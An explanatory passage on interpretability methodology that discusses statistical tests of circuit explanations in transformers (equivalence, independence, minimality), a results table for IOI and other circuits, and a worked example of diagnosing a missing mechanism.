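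A residual that recurs across training runs may still be an artefact. For example, every transformer with LayerNorm may partly repair itself after an ablation by rescaling. Some real mechanisms may not recur, since networks trained on the same modular addition task can learn either the clock or the pizza algorithm. Most researchers also can't afford to train a large language model several times.

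Retraining an SAE with a different seed tests the explanation while leaving the network unchanged. Heap and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose (2025) on SAEs that learn different features from the same data. If a residual disappears with a new seed, it may have been due to chance in how the first SAE was trained.

### Formal hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for circuits. Three of them are strict:

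- **Equivalence:** the circuit should outscore the full model on about half of the prompts (between 40% and 60%).
- **Independence:** after the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a randomly added path usually does.

Two circuits compiled by Tracr passed all three tests. Four circuits from trained transformers did less well. (In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small has to complete a range of years with a later year.)

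| Circuit | Prompts on which it outscored the model | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 24% | 0.01 | Failed; about 20% of connections unnecessary |
| Greater-than | 7% | Below 0.001 | Failed; about 50% unnecessary |
| Python documentation | 10% | 0.01 | Passed in the main text, failed in the appendix |
| Induction | 3% | 0.669 | Passed |

The independence result for IOI is the most relevant to a missing mechanism because it suggests that the rest of the model still carries information about the task after the circuit is removed. But the two scores could also be related because some prompts are easier for any part of the model.

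The equivalence test considers how often the circuit scores higher than the full model and ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt therefore fails, while one that scores two logits above it on half of the prompts and two below it on the rest passes.

A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when there is no significant discrepancy, so it is more likely to pass when tested on fewer prompts. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

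More lenient tests compared the IOI circuit with random circuits. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so its failure on the strict tests doesn't mean it is arbitrary. Tests that removed the circuit were less informative. Removing it did more harm than ablating the whole model when the replacement values came from altered prompts, but not when they were zero.

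### A worked verdict

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has an average logit difference of 4.00 and a circuit that omits 100 heads keeps 3.48, or 87%. Across 2,500 test prompts, the gap between the model and the circuit has a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Test | Result | What it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Gap of 0.52, standard error 0.03 | A real gap |
| Change of ablation | Gap between 0.44 and 0.60 with three methods | A real gap, or an error all three share |
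| New prompts | "The prompt has a third name" explains 36% of the variance on new templates | Missing mechanism |
| Concentration | Four heads, chosen on other prompts, close 0.36 of the gap | Missing mechanism |
| Graded response | Weakening the four heads steadily lowers scores on prompts with a third name | Missing mechanism, weakly |
| Matched controls | 1 of 200 equally important sets does as much harm on those prompts (p = 0.01) | Missing mechanism |
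| More capacity | Adding the four heads raises the circuit to 96% | Nothing new; same experiment as concentration |
| Other seeds | Not tested | Neither |

The gap is 17 standard errors from zero, but the planted circuits show that a correct circuit can have a gap this large. The pattern across prompts is better evidence of a missing mechanism, because the gap averages 2.08 on the quarter of prompts with a third name and zero on the rest. Four heads account for most of the gap, and ablating other, equally important sets of heads rarely does as much harm on the three-name prompts.

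The circuit therefore probably lacks a mechanism for handling a third name, which accounts for about 0.36 of the 0.52. This is not certain, because nobody has worked out what the four heads compute or looked for them in another network. The remaining 0.16 is still unexplained.

If 60 of the 200 matched sets did as much harm instead of one, with all other results unchanged, the p-value would rise from 0.01 to 0.30. The rule about third names would still predict the gap, but perhaps only because those prompts are harder and fail first under any damage. The four heads might be important to the model in general, like the first MLP in GPT-2 small. The verdict would be undecided, and the sensible next step would be to compare these prompts with others that are equally hard for the intact model.

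### Why failing every test doesn't rule out a mechanism

In an invented example, a network adds 1 to the score when two yes-or-no properties of the prompt match and subtracts 1 when they differ. All four combinations are equally common. The network contains two copies of this mechanism, each spread over 1,000 neurons, and either copy alone can produce the full effect. A researcher's circuit omits both copies.

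The mechanism can be described exactly in one sentence, and anyone who thought to compare the two properties could predict the gap on every prompt, but these tests don't reveal it. The average gap is zero, so there is nothing to compare with the sampling error. Neither property predicts the gap alone, and neither does a regression that adds their separate effects. Restoring a few neurons makes little difference. Weakening or removing either copy of the mechanism has no effect because the other takes over, so the graded and matched-control tests detect nothing. Adding more features for the separate properties to the explanation doesn't help, and networks trained from other seeds may have learned another method.

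Tests can also miss a real gap when there is too little data. If the true gap is 0.2 logits and the standard error is also 0.2, a test at the usual 5% level will detect the gap only about 17% of the time. A compact proof can put an upper bound on the harm the unexplained parts do, but a small effect can still be structured rather than random.

A failed search is more informative if the researcher knows what it could have found. The researcher can measure this with planted circuits by leaving a known part out of the explanation, running the same tests, and counting how often they detect the omission.
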